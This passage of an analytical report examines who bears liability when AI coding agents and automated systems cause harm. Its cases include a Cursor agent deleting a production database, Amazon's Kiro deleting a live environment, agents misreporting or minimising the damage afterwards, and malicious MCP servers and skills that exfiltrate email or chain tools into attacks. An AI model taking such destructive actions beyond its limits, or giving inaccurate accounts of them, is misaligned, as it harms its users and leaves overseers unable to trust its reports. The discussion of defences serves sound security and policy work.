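The two companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything. Abdelwahab answers that customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment such as staging. Those limits restrict where a token works, but PocketOS needed to restrict which actions it could take. The domains probably belonged to the live service, so the token would have needed access to production and might still have been able to delete the production volume. Of the token types Abdelwahab lists, he describes only the one for outside apps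 as having permissions granular enough to restrict actions.

Customers also could not count on a rescue like the one PocketOS got. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had erased the contents of a database but left the volume in place. After being told that Railway could do nothing, this customer cited Railway's post about PocketOS and asked to escalate the case. The customer was then told that this was a different scenario, which "doesn't have the same safeguards".

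### What the confession is worth

News coverage focused on the agent's written apology. The agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given," and added that it had guessed without checking and had not read Railway's documentation. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing".

The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it acted. When someone asks a language model to explain an earlier action, the model writes new text based on the conversation so far. Here, that included the rules, the command and a question from a customer whose data was gone. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also notes that agents tend to produce what will appease the user. An apology was therefore likely whether or not it described what led to the deletion.

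Some of the agent's statements can be checked against Cursor's logs, which should show which rules the model had received and whether it opened Railway's documentation. Its claim that it "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging is harder to verify. A record of that assumption from before the agent sent the request would be much better evidence. Its claim to have broken "every principle" is an exaggeration, at least for the rule about git commands.

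The Replit case shows how unreliable these accounts can be. That agent also confessed to a "catastrophic failure on my part", but it told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that he could not restore the database. Lemkin tried anyway and restored it.

An agent's account of the harm it caused isn't always a confession, either. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a customer reported that on May 13, 2026, Cursor's agent wiped about 250 gigabytes from a production server after he typed only "sync". He complained that the agent's reasoning afterwards played down the damage. Cursor's staff asked him for the exact command, the request ID and his auto-run setting at the time. The same three details would clear up most of what is unclear about the PocketOS deletion.

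A court would probably not treat the agent's apology as an admission by anyone. An admission can be used against the party that makes it, or sometimes against the employer of the person who makes it. The agent is neither a party nor an employee, so its use of "I" doesn't make the apology an admission by Cursor or Anthropic.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In an earlier incident, a single company, Amazon, had built the agent, employed the engineers who used it and run the system that failed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon Web Services (AWS) system had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. According to the newspaper's sources, Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

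Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected because of a misconfigured role. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a command typed by hand. Amazon also stressed that the incident was limited to one region and one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

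Kiro may have made an error even if Amazon is right about the permissions. Narrower permissions would have blocked Kiro's plan, and a more careful plan would have kept the service up, so both the permissions and the plan were causes under the test that Porter and colleagues use. That a person could have done the same thing shows that the permissions were dangerous, not that deleting the environment was a sensible choice. To decide whether the agent made things worse, one would need to know how often engineers with those permissions delete a live system to fix a fault, and how often Kiro does. Amazon hasn't published either figure.

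"User error" is more persuasive as a claim about duty. Software has no duties, so only a person could have failed in one. But that person may not have been the user. A different engineer might have configured the role, and the team that built Kiro had a duty to make it cautious about deleting things.

The label Amazon gave the outage mainly affected Kiro's reputation, since Amazon bore the cost either way. When separate companies are involved, the label can determine who pays. Cooper used similar language about PocketOS, blaming a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. In the same sentence, he acknowledged that Railway's old API lacked the delay.

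### Who pays under the contracts

Most losses of this kind never lead to a ruling on who was careless, because contracts between the businesses already determine who bears them. A supplier typically provides its software "as is", meaning it does not promise that the software will work. It also excludes liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and caps any remaining liability.

Anthropic's commercial terms, which are typical, exclude liability for lost revenue and lost data, and cap liability at the "Fees paid by Customer" over the previous 12 months. Those terms bind whoever bought access to the model, probably Cursor in this case. PocketOS's own contracts were with Cursor and Railway.

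A liability cap based on fees does not depend on the size of the damage. Suppose PocketOS paid Railway $500 a month and lost $200,000. With a cap of 12 months' fees, it could recover at most $6,000, or 3% of its loss. AWS's standard agreement limits a customer's claim to what it paid for the service that failed, which could be nothing for Cost Explorer because it is free to view. Customers in mainland China, where the Kiro outage reportedly occurred, have separate contracts with local operators.

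A business that can't recover under its contract might sue for negligence, but the economic loss rule may block the claim. In many common law jurisdictions, a claimant generally can't recover in negligence for a purely financial loss, meaning one without injury to a person or damage to property. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a factory. The factory recovered £768 for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that batch, but not the £1,767 it would have earned on four more batches while the power was off.

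The rule exists because financial losses spread without any obvious limit. A contractor who cuts one cable may stop thousands of businesses from trading for a day, and can't price that risk or insure against it. Where the two sides have a contract, courts add that they could have negotiated over the risk. That argument is less convincing for a small company that accepted a cloud provider's standard terms online.

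For PocketOS, much would depend on whether deleted data counts as damaged property. American courts have disagreed about this in insurance disputes. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona decided that physical damage could include lost data. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data is not tangible property. The European Union's new product liability rules provide compensation for lost data, except data used for professional purposes.

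The car rental firms are in a worse position. They have no contract with Cursor or Railway, and they lost mostly bookings and staff time, which are purely financial losses. Their only contract is with PocketOS, which may well have capped its liability to them.

The main way around a cap is to prove gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary lapse. Many contracts exclude it from the cap, and some courts refuse to apply a cap to it. Delta Air Lines is trying this against the security firm CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in July 2024. Delta puts its losses at more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike said its contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta's gross negligence claim go ahead, noting its allegation that testing the update on one computer would have revealed the fault. PocketOS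 could argue that Railway's failure to include a delay was just as basic, but its data was restored, so it would be suing only over a weekend of disruption.

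## Harmful tools from public registries

Railway's API worked as documented when it deleted PocketOS's database. Other tools do harm because their publishers were malicious or careless. Many agents get their tools from public registries, where almost anyone can publish software, and whoever approves such a tool may know nothing about its publisher.

### How a tool reaches an agent

Agents commonly get two kinds of tool from public registries, MCP servers and skills. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers often publish these servers on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to carry out a task. ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became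 very popular in early 2026.

A publisher uploads a tool with a name and a description, and a user installs it. The agent's model then reads the description to decide when to use the tool, usually without reading the code. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13% contained high-risk operations that their documentation left out. Unit 42, a security research group, points out that once a harmful skill is installed, it can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. An outside service would record those actions as the agent's own.

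An approval policy typically identifies a tool by its name. Suppose an engineer reads the code of version 1 of a tool called "mailer", and the company then allows its agent to send email with it. The publisher releases version 2, and the company's software installs it automatically. The rule still permits "mailer", so the engineer's approval now covers code the engineer has never seen.

Reading the agent's request doesn't help either. If the agent asks to email a customer, the policy can check the customer's address and the message, but not a second recipient that the tool's code adds afterwards.

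### The postmark-mcp case

Companies use Postmark to send emails such as invoices and password resets. Postmark had put the code for its MCP server on GitHub, but not on npm. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer with no connection to Postmark uploaded a copy to npm as postmark-mcp on September 15, 2025. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer.

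Koi, the security company that discovered this, reports that the 15 earlier versions worked properly and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns harmful. According to these dates, though, postmark-mcp had been clean for only about two days. A deployer that refused any package less than a month old would not have installed it.

The scale is uncertain. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week and assumed that a fifth were in active use, which would mean about 300 organisations and between 3,000 and 15,000 copied emails a day, but it admits that its figures are guesswork. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Downloads are a poor measure of users because one company may download a package many times, and some of these downloads must have been of clean versions.

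The publisher deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but did not reply. Koi also reported the package to npm and mentions no response. On September 26, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the package as malicious from version 1.0.16. None of this removed the copies already installed, which kept copying emails. Postmark said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and told users to remove it, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

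A deployer's provenance record that covered only the agent's tool calls would not have revealed the theft, because those calls showed ordinary emails to the right people. The extra recipient would have appeared in the email logs.

### What audits of ClawHub found

In early 2026, Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By February 16, it had found 824 among more than 10,700 skills (Koi, 2026). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that another security team traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts. Publishing a skill required only one file and an account more than a week old, and ClawHub did not verify publishers' identities.

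By April the registry was more than twenty times as large as when Koi examined it. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) describes a program that searched 66,157 skills and picked out 2,473 candidates, of which human reviewers confirmed 627 as malicious. That is just under 1%, compared with Koi's original 12%, but the drop isn't a fair measure of improvement because the methods and the size of the registry differed. Two publishers accounted for 88% of the confirmed cases, and a later check of ClawHub's records found that all of those publishers' malicious skills were gone.

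SkillProbe applied a much broader standard. In March, Guo and colleagues had an AI model audit the 2,500 most-downloaded skills for malicious code, mismatches between description and code, and risks in combination with other skills. Their system approved 9.9% of the skills with no findings and 59.8% with minor ones. It gave the remaining 30.4% a "conditional" verdict, for small discrepancies or points that a person should check, and rejected none. Yet they write that over 90% "failed to pass rigorous auditing". The verdicts also depended on which model did the audit. On the 20 most popular skills, one model gave conditional verdicts to 45% and another to 5%.

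Deciding that a skill is malicious also requires a judgement about its author's intent. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) call a skill malicious if it was designed to compromise its user, and risky if it has a legitimate purpose but behaves dangerously. When they re-examined 157 skills that earlier researchers had labelled malicious, they confirmed only 95. The rest were risky, suspicious or harmless.

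ClawHub's own scanners give users little help in spotting harmful skills. One of them, from NVIDIA, recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills that Yang and colleagues checked. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Reviewers also judged a sample of 180 skills for the paper. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, which is a wider category than malicious skills.

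Better scanners would still raise many false alarms, because most skills are harmless. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the best scanner used by any registry they studied missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 new skills were malicious, that scanner would catch about 95 of them and flag about 1,760 harmless skills. Only one warning in 20 would be right, so a registry could not simply block everything its scanner flagged.

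### Tools that are safe on their own

Two tools can each pass review and still cause harm when used together. Suppose a retailer's agent has one tool that looks up customer records and another that posts updates to a public website. A reviewer could reasonably approve both. But a mistake, or an instruction planted in something the agent read, could lead it to pass customer records to the website tool. The agent would then publish private data even though both tools worked as described.

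SkillProbe looks for such pairs by labelling what each skill produces and accepts. It found 499 skills with at least one risk of this kind and drew 75,373 links between them. A link means only that two skills share a type of risk, so two skills that could both leak data count as linked even if neither would ever supply anything to the other. Guo and colleagues cite better evidence of the danger, an experiment in which researchers chained individually harmless tools into attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

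Neither the publishers of the retailer's two skills nor a registry that reviews skills one at a time could have known that anyone would install them together. As the deployer, the retailer chose the combination, so it has the main duty to guard against the risk. A rule that tests each tool call separately would pass both calls. The retailer needs a rule that stops the agent from posting anything publicly after it has read customer records.

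### Publishers, paid and unpaid

A publisher who hides a function that steals data is the easiest party to blame, though victims often have the most trouble collecting damages from that publisher. The deployer's approval is unlikely to help the publisher, who obtained it by concealing what the tool did. Koi describes the postmark-mcp publisher as a Paris software engineer using his real name, so a victim would have known whom to pursue, but the owners of 12 barely verified ClawHub accounts may be impossible to find.

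Claims against a careless publisher rest mainly on negligence. If a skill leaves passwords in an unprotected file, the claimant must show that a reasonable developer would have avoided this, and the economic loss rule may still bar recovery of purely financial losses. Intent can be hard to establish from the code alone. An unprotected password file might be a trap or a beginner's mistake, though a hidden line that copies every email to the publisher has no innocent explanation.

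Many careless publishers are unpaid, so they have no earnings from which to pay damages, and they typically release their code under licences that disclaim all warranties. American strict liability law applies to people in the business of supplying products, while the "ordinary individual who makes the isolated sale" is liable only for negligence. It would be unreasonable to expect a volunteer to audit every release as a company would. But withdrawing a tool takes minutes, so even a volunteer would struggle to justify leaving one up after learning it was dangerous.

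### The case against the registry

The European Union has legislated on component makers and online platforms, but American courts have had to fit marketplaces into older law. Heather Oberdorf lost the sight in one eye when a dog collar bought on Amazon broke. Neither she nor Amazon could find the seller, The Furry Gang. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Heather Oberdorf v. Amazon.com Inc* (2019), the majority held that Amazon itself counted as a seller under Pennsylvania law, and so could be strictly liable. It asked four questions, which also suit a tool registry:

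| Question | Amazon, according to the majority | A free tool registry |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the only party the victim can reach? | Yes, the seller had vanished | Often, if it doesn't verify publishers |
| Would liability encourage safety? | Yes, Amazon could remove listings | Yes, it can remove tools and close accounts |
| Can it stop defective products better than the user can? | Yes, it receives reports of defects | Probably, though its scanners make many errors |
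| Can it spread the cost? | Yes, through sellers' fees | Hardly, if it charges nothing |

The court vacated the ruling in August 2019 to rehear the case, as *The Cost of Business* recounts, and later referred the question to Pennsylvania's Supreme Court. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Seller Liability Issue Dropped at Pennsylvania High Court* (2020) reports that the parties then ended the case, leaving the question unanswered.

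The California Court of Appeal's *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020) is firmer authority. Angela Bolger said that a replacement laptop battery had exploded and burned her. Amazon had stored the battery, taken her $12.30 payment, shipped the battery in an Amazon box and kept $4.87 in fees. The court held that this role could make Amazon strictly liable, regardless of what the role was called. Another California court followed the decision in *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC* (Justia). Courts elsewhere disagreed, including two listed by Proskauer that held Amazon was not a seller.

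Like Amazon's warehouse, a registry stores and delivers the tool. But payment and commission mattered a great deal in *Bolger*, and a free registry takes neither. The kind of loss is an even bigger obstacle, because strict liability excludes purely economic loss, as the California court noted, and copied emails would be hard to count as injury or property damage. Most victims of a harmful tool would therefore probably lose even if the court treated the registry as a seller.

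Registries can also invoke Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability as publishers of other people's content. Both courts held that it did not protect Amazon from liability for its part in the sale, but the Third Circuit held that it did bar the claim that Amazon had failed to warn buyers. A free registry has no part in a sale, so more of what it does looks like publishing. It can also argue, on practical grounds, that nobody could have carefully read all 65,175 skills listed on ClawHub in June 2026, and that a registry liable for every one might have to stop accepting skills from volunteers.

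Negligence is the more promising claim, especially if a registry ignored a specific report. In *Fox v. Amazon*, one of the cases on Proskauer's list, the court rejected strict liability for a defective hoverboard but let a negligence claim proceed because Amazon had taken on a duty when it chose to warn buyers. A registry that scans its tools and labels them clean might take on a similar duty, and the label would be its own statement rather than the publisher's. This could discourage scanning, since a registry with no scanner avoids that risk. A court could reduce the problem by requiring registries to act promptly on credible reports, which is inexpensive, rather than requiring every scan to be accurate.

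The deployer is usually the easiest party for an outsider to reach. It chose the tool, gave it access and wrote the rule that approved it. In the postmark-mcp case, the confusion was understandable because Postmark's GitHub project had the same name as the npm package, but checking Postmark's documentation would have shown that the company did not offer the package. Under the Hand test, a few minutes of checking is a small burden before giving a stranger's code access to a company's email.

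### What signing and pinning prove

A digital signature lets a deployer confirm that the holder of a particular secret key released a file and that nobody has altered it since. This helps against impersonation if the deployer knows whose key to expect. A package signed by someone other than Postmark should have raised doubts. Impersonators remain active. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes an npm package that imitated the name of an official database tool for agents.

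A signature does not prove what the code does. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed all 16 versions with the same valid key. A signature also does not prove that the rightful owner was using the key or the account. Microsoft (2026) described an attack in June on Mastra, a toolkit for building agents, in which an attacker used a compromised publisher account to release a harmful version on npm. Mastra's public source code contained no matching change, so comparing the package with its source could have caught the harmful version.

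Version pinning means installing one exact version and refusing others until someone approves them. The strictest form also records a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, so that any change to the file produces a mismatch. Pinning postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have kept a company's emails private, but a company that first installed the tool at 1.0.16 would have pinned the version that stole emails.

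Deployers also have to pin a package's dependencies. The harmful Mastra release depended on another package at "^1.11.21", which means that version or any later one below 2.0, and npm supplied the malicious 1.11.22. Even with everything pinned, a tool that passes its work to the publisher's server can start behaving differently while the installed files stay the same. Pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review updates regularly.

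Pinning helps decide responsibility mainly by tying an approval to particular code. If the approval names a version and a hash, the company can show whether its reviewer passed the harmful code or an update bypassed the review. The company should also keep its own copy of the files, because public copies may not remain available. Xiong and Zhang found that the public archive of ClawHub's skill files had become inaccessible between March and June 2026.

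## Knight Capital and Citigroup: who answers for automated trading controls

Stockbrokers relied on software to approve orders long before companies had AI agents. A broker's systems can pass an order to an exchange in less than a millisecond, usually before anyone looks at it. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, decided in advance who must answer for those approvals. Regulators have since applied rules of this kind to two large errors, by Knight Capital in New Jersey and Citigroup in London.

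### The market access rule

Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Many of them let customers such as hedge funds trade under the broker's identification code, sometimes without checking the orders. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which adopted the rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes, it would send $720 million of orders.

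Under the rule, software must check every electronic order before it reaches the market. It must reject orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset total, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. Sending a bad order and quickly cancelling it doesn't satisfy the rule, according to SEC staff in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). A similar rule for refunds would have required the retailer in the earlier example to cap total refunds.

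The broker must keep "direct and exclusive control" of the checks, but it can delegate some of the work:

| Task | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Building, hosting and maintaining the software | A supplier independent of the customer, if the broker investigates the product |
| Changing the limits | The broker, or a supplier acting on its specific instruction |
| Certain regulatory checks that depend on knowing the end customer | A customer that is itself a registered broker, under a written contract |
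| Controlling the financial limits and the checks for mistaken orders | Only the broker |

The broker remains responsible in every case. It can't rely on a supplier's assurance alone that the software works, even if the supplier is an exchange. The SEC also barred brokers from relying on checks built by the customers whose orders those checks were meant to control, because those customers would "in effect, police themselves".

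Every year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them. Some firms asked the SEC to accept the signature of a chief risk officer or an outside firm instead. The SEC refused, arguing that the risks were serious enough to need the attention of the most senior management.

The rule therefore makes a firm, and a person within it, responsible before anything goes wrong. The broker sets the limits itself, and must be able to explain each figure and record its reasons for changing one. *Market Access Rule*, a publication by FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists unreasonable limits, missing explanations and poor control of temporary changes among its findings at firms.

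### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On August 1, 2012, its order router, a program called SMARS, began flooding the market with orders that no customer had placed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

SMARS filled each customer's order by sending smaller orders to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg did this, using a counter to stop once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if it had been used.

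In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to open. It reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server on August 1, they switched on Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

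From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody had acted on this warning when the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't normally read them. It would be harsh to blame the recipients, because nobody had made them responsible for checking these messages.

Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but those servers then began running Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router from the market.

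Knight lacked several checks that could have limited the damage. Its software didn't compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which should have exposed the fault almost at once. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't stop any orders, and Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff could see the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

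The SEC wrote that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have averted the event. This is a very clear case under the Hand test. If a second technician had cost $100, the check would have been worth making as long as it had more than a one in 4.6 million chance of preventing the $460 million loss.

### Whom the SEC held responsible

The SEC brought the case only against the brokerage company Knight Capital Americas, in its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The order imposed nothing on the technician, the engineers who had moved the counter, the people who received the emails or the chief executive.

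The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it probably gave the firm little extra reason to be careful. The money went to the US Treasury, and the order gave no compensation to other investors who got worse prices because Knight's trades had moved share prices.

The rule's main advantage over an ordinary negligence claim is that a regulator doesn't have to wait for harm. The SEC found that Knight had been in breach since at least July 14, 2011, more than a year before the losses. It could have brought a case in that time if an inspector had found that the $2 million limit wasn't connected to any control that could block orders.

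The chief executive's certificate should have helped to expose this. The one he signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as a violation by the firm, but accepted that the wording was a drafting mistake and that he believed he was certifying the controls themselves.

Better wording in the certification would not have changed the outcome, because Knight's CEO would have signed that too. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, and all of them believed the firm complied. The reviews behind those signatures had largely consisted of listing Knight's existing controls and confirming that they worked. Nobody had considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had a smaller accident when a trading desk used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million.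 Knight fixed that system but didn't look for the same weakness elsewhere.

At Knight, certification produced a chain of people who each relied on the person below. Certification still gives a chief executive a strong reason to ask questions, and we can't tell from one failure how many others it has prevented. But a company that made an executive certify its agents' approval policy could easily get the same result as Knight, unless the executive also had to see the policy tested against a malfunctioning agent.

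### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On May 2, 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The tool that usually helped assemble such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order by hand and mistakenly typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. That created an order to sell 58 million units of a share index, worth $444 billion.

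The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates conduct in British markets, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that the trader checked the order by looking at a field that normally showed an order's value. The price feed behind it was down, so the software multiplied 58 million units by a default price of minus one. The screen showed –58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields had the correct value, but the trader didn't look at them.

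A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some were for hard blocks, which no trader could override. The trader dismissed the rest, which were soft blocks, with one click, much as most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command. The soft block on the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and didn't show the total, again because of the missing price data. A final confirmation box showed a total of about $196 billion for the remaining orders, and the trader clicked "OK".

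The software handled the 349 orders in the basket as follows:

| What happened | Orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they began to execute | 242 | $163 billion |
| Nothing stopped them until the trader cancelled | 42 | $25 billion |

The controls stopped most of the basket. Citigroup sold only $1.4 billion of the rest, largely because the trading program was spreading the sales over the whole day. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

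The trader who made the mistake also discovered it, and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after placing them. The team that normally monitored such trades was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

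### Why Citigroup paid for the design of its controls

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, also investigated. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) called the typing mistake only the "immediate cause" of the error. The PRA fined Citigroup's London trading company £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Both regulators addressed their notices to the company alone, and neither named the trader.

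Citigroup's main failing was that its London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The equivalent desk in New York had installed one in May 2013, nine years before the error, and by 2022 it stopped any basket above $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order. Because Citigroup already used this control in New York, it could hardly argue that the precaution was unknown or too expensive.

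The FCA fined Citigroup mainly for this failing, which meant that such a mistake could have happened on any day for nine years. It took 15% of the £480.8 million that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, or £72.1 million, to reflect the seriousness of the breach. It then deducted 45% after weighing Citigroup's record against its repairs and cooperation, and applied the settlement discount. The $48 million loss was only one factor in setting the 15%.

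The trader was careless to confirm an order more than 3,000 times the intended size when the correct total was on the screen. But traders will sometimes make typing errors, and a firm that shows them hundreds of warnings at once should expect them to stop reading. Only the firm could redesign the pop-up or add the hard block. Fining the trader instead would have left the next one with the same screen, and a fined firm can still discipline its employees.

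Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block in London within two weeks, but an error that turned $58 million into $3 billion would still pass it. Other controls, including warnings that a trader can dismiss, would have to catch errors below the limit. A company that sets a spending limit for an agent has the same problem, because a limit high enough for its largest legitimate payment will also allow large mistakes in ordinary payments.

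### What the records proved

The regulators reconstructed both failures in detail. At Knight, the SEC identified the server the technician had missed and the number of emails sent before the market opened. At Citigroup, the regulators established which field the trader had typed in, what the screen displayed and which control stopped each group of orders.

Citigroup knew about some of the weaknesses before the error. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks in the order-entry software, and warned that mistaken orders might disrupt the market. The PRA had also criticised the firm's trading controls repeatedly since 2018. Together, these findings make it very hard to call the error unforeseeable.

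Records of changes to the limits mattered too, because a log of only the current limits would not have shown two problems. The first involved a control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far after the trader placed the order. In March 2020, when the pandemic was making prices jump, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it until after the error. In a separate system, traders changed a limit about 985 times in 14 months without the approval that the firm's policy required, which they didn't know they needed.

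The market access rule also requires a broker to keep a written description of its controls. Knight's was incomplete for about a year, and the SEC treated that as a violation in itself. After the PocketOS deletion, by contrast, nobody outside the companies could tell which approval setting had been on, and no one was penalised for that under a comparable rule.

### How far the comparison reaches

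Knight and Citigroup were licensed firms in a closely supervised industry. Their regulators could demand internal documents, and the PRA ordered an outside expert's review of Citigroup's controls. Most companies that deploy agents don't need a licence to do so, and after an accident a customer may have to sue before seeing any logs. Knight and Citigroup both settled, so no court reviewed the regulators' reasoning.

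Choosing the responsible firm was also easier for the SEC. It picked the broker, which provided access to the market and whose identification code was on the trades. In the PocketOS case, the first reason points to Railway, which provided access to the database, and the second points to PocketOS, which owned the token. Neither points to Cursor, whose software applied the approval policy. A market access rule for agents would have to choose between the access provider and the token owner, and choosing the token owner would often put the burden on the smallest firm involved.

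The requirement of exclusive control would also be a problem. A broker may let a supplier upgrade the broker's checks, but the broker must investigate the changes. A company using Claude Code's auto mode would likewise have to investigate every change Anthropic made to the default rules, and few companies are likely to read them that closely.

Trades are also easier to check automatically. An order has a price, a quantity and an account, and software can compare all of them with fixed limits. But a request to delete a storage volume doesn't show whether the volume holds test files or three months of bookings. Fixed limits therefore work much better for an agent that makes payments than for one that manages files or writes code.

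An exchange keeps its own record of the orders brokers send it. This helped Citigroup in May 2021, when its systems began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second. The exchange noticed the orders and told Citigroup. Citigroup's own monitoring had raised no alarm, because the alarm depended on a check for duplicate orders that a software bug had switched off about four months earlier without anyone noticing. An AI agent working inside one company's systems may have no outside party watching what it does.

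## Three rulings on automated decisions: Quoine, Air Canada and Workday

American brokers knew in advance that they would be held responsible for their automated controls because of an SEC rule. Most companies that let software make decisions have no such rule, so after an accident a judge has to apply law that developed for people. Judges and tribunals have done this in a Singapore case about cryptocurrency trades, a Canadian case about a chatbot, and an ongoing American case about job applications.

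### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned an exchange for cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. Quoine ran the exchange and was also its main market-maker, keeping offers to buy and sell open so that others could trade. A Quoine program set those offers using prices from other exchanges. B2C2 traded on Quoine's exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

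On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched outside prices. The program stopped placing new orders for ether against bitcoin, and Quoine got no warning because the relevant error message was switched off. Over the next six days, trading used up most of the existing orders. By April 19 so few remained that the exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine might be unable to repay it. The software automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available.

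The best price available came from B2C2. Boonen's software set its prices from other traders' orders, and he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether to use when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when it would have received about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". A risk notice on its website reserved the right to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the judges held that the notice was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to rely mainly on the law of mistake.

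### The programmer's knowledge

In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other side did not know of the mistake but ought to have, and behaved unconscionably. Both tests depend on somebody's state of mind, but two programs had made these contracts around midnight, with nobody watching.

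The court decided, by four to one, to examine what the programmer knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, and it could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The majority therefore looked at why Boonen had chosen the figure of 10 bitcoin that the software asked for. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such an offer, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that mistake.

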